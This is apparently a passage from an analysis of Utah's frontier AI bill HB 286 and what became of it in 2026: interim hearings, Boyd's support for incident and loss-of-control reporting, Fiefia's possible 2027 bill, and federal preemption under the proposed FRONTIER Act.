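Boyd was calmer than Cox about the danger, but his position on policy was similar. He said lawmakers could consider protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report their models' capabilities. KSL called these "recommendations", which slightly overstates what he said.

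Boyd's reasoning also supports HB 286's provisions for reports on internal use and on loss of control, which got little attention during the session. He said that the recent hacking incidents involved advanced models the public could not use, that nobody knew whether companies had disclosed all the problems, and that transparency was therefore the best way to monitor the technology. The reports would have given his office some of that information.

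The Hugging Face attack might have counted as a reportable loss of control, but OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether it did. If OpenAI had reported it, Boyd's office could still have kept the report from the public.

McCay, who had lost his primary but was still a senator, remained sceptical. He told KSL that companies already faced legal consequences if their technology caused harm, and that he was "cautious" about whether government would make things better.

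### The study that Schultz promised

House Speaker Mike Schultz had said in February that the House would keep studying HB 286. Legislators usually do such work in interim committees, which meet between sessions, and the September hearing covered some of the same topics as the bill. Boyd suggested two of the bill's main ideas. But KSL's account of the hearing does not mention HB 286 or any discussion among lawmakers of the objections Schultz had raised, such as the bill's effect on national security.

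Boyd told the Deseret News (*Utahns speak their minds on AI policy*, 2026) that the Legislature also has an AI working group that talks regularly with his office. He said he was working with legislators on AI in health care, the effects of chatbots on children, and mental health, but did not mention frontier model developers.

Legislators therefore studied AI between the sessions, but there is no public evidence that they studied this bill. The working group may have discussed it privately, but it has not published any conclusions.

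### Plans for 2027

In March Fiefia had raised the possibility of a stronger bill in 2027. On 29 November Broadband Breakfast still treated it as an open question whether he would bring a frontier AI bill to the Senate. The article, which previewed a 1 December debate in Washington on federal preemption, said Fiefia was due to speak there. It also repeated the mistaken claim that HB 286 died in the Senate.

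There is no sign that he or anyone else had filed a successor to HB 286 by early December. That is only weak evidence of his intentions, because he did not publish HB 286 until the day before the 2026 session opened, and the 2027 session also starts in January.

Rikard-Bell (2026), in *It's too late for the midterms, but Utah lawmakers want AI out*, reported in August that lawmakers also wanted to restrict how election campaigns use AI. Such a law would regulate a particular use of AI, and Utah's leaders have accepted rules of that kind more readily than rules for developers. Banta (2026), in *Utah is studying AI in the wild today*, reported that lawmakers expected to set other new AI regulations while Boyd's office studied where the state might need them.

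As a senator, Fiefia would start any new bill in the Senate, which rejected HB 438, his chatbot bill. McCay and Adams will have left the Senate, and it will have a new president. Cann expected the new president to be the most profound change from the primaries. A Senate bill would avoid the House's deadline for taking up its own members' bills, but it would still need a majority in the House, whose leaders kept HB 286 from a vote.

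### Federal preemption in early December 2026

Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI rules by early December, so Utah remained free to enact a bill like HB 286. Two proposals from 2026 would have prevented it from doing so.

The first proposal was a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which House members released in June. According to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026), it would have preempted state AI laws for three years. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the preemption in a letter dated 16 June, a week before his primary. They warned that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize" it in court. Fiefia had not signed the March letter asking Trump to stop blocking state bills.

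The second, the FRONTIER Act, is closer to HB 286 and uses the same computing threshold. Its sponsors are Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Broadband Breakfast reported that Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing duties on developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Most of HB 286 falls into those categories, including its public safety plans, risk summaries and reports to the state.

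Other parts might survive. A savings clause keeps state rules that protect minors, which could cover a child protection plan. Broadband Breakfast does not list whistleblower protection among the barred subjects. The FRONTIER Act lacks such protection, according to the forum post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, although the June draft had included strong protections. The act would let members of the public report incidents to a federal official, but would not stop an AI company from firing an employee who did so. A Utah law could prohibit such firings.

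Two summaries of the act disagree about which state laws it would override. Broadband Breakfast reported that, under a summary Trahan published on 19 November, state laws more protective than the act would stand. The forum post cites a sponsor's summary that lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law among those the act would override. Unless the summaries describe different drafts, at least one is wrong, and a court would look first at the wording of the act. If Trahan's summary is right, Utah could still pass HB 286 with stricter rules than the federal ones. Fiefia would do better to write a smaller bill on children and whistleblowers if the other summary is right.

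Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before then. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. A Democratic majority would not necessarily protect state laws, since one of the act's two sponsors is a Democrat.

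Trump's position was unclear. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). HB 286 could count as either guardrails or robust regulation, because it would have let companies choose their own safeguards but fined them for breaking their promises. Neither remark was about state laws, and the White House had not withdrawn its objection to the bill.
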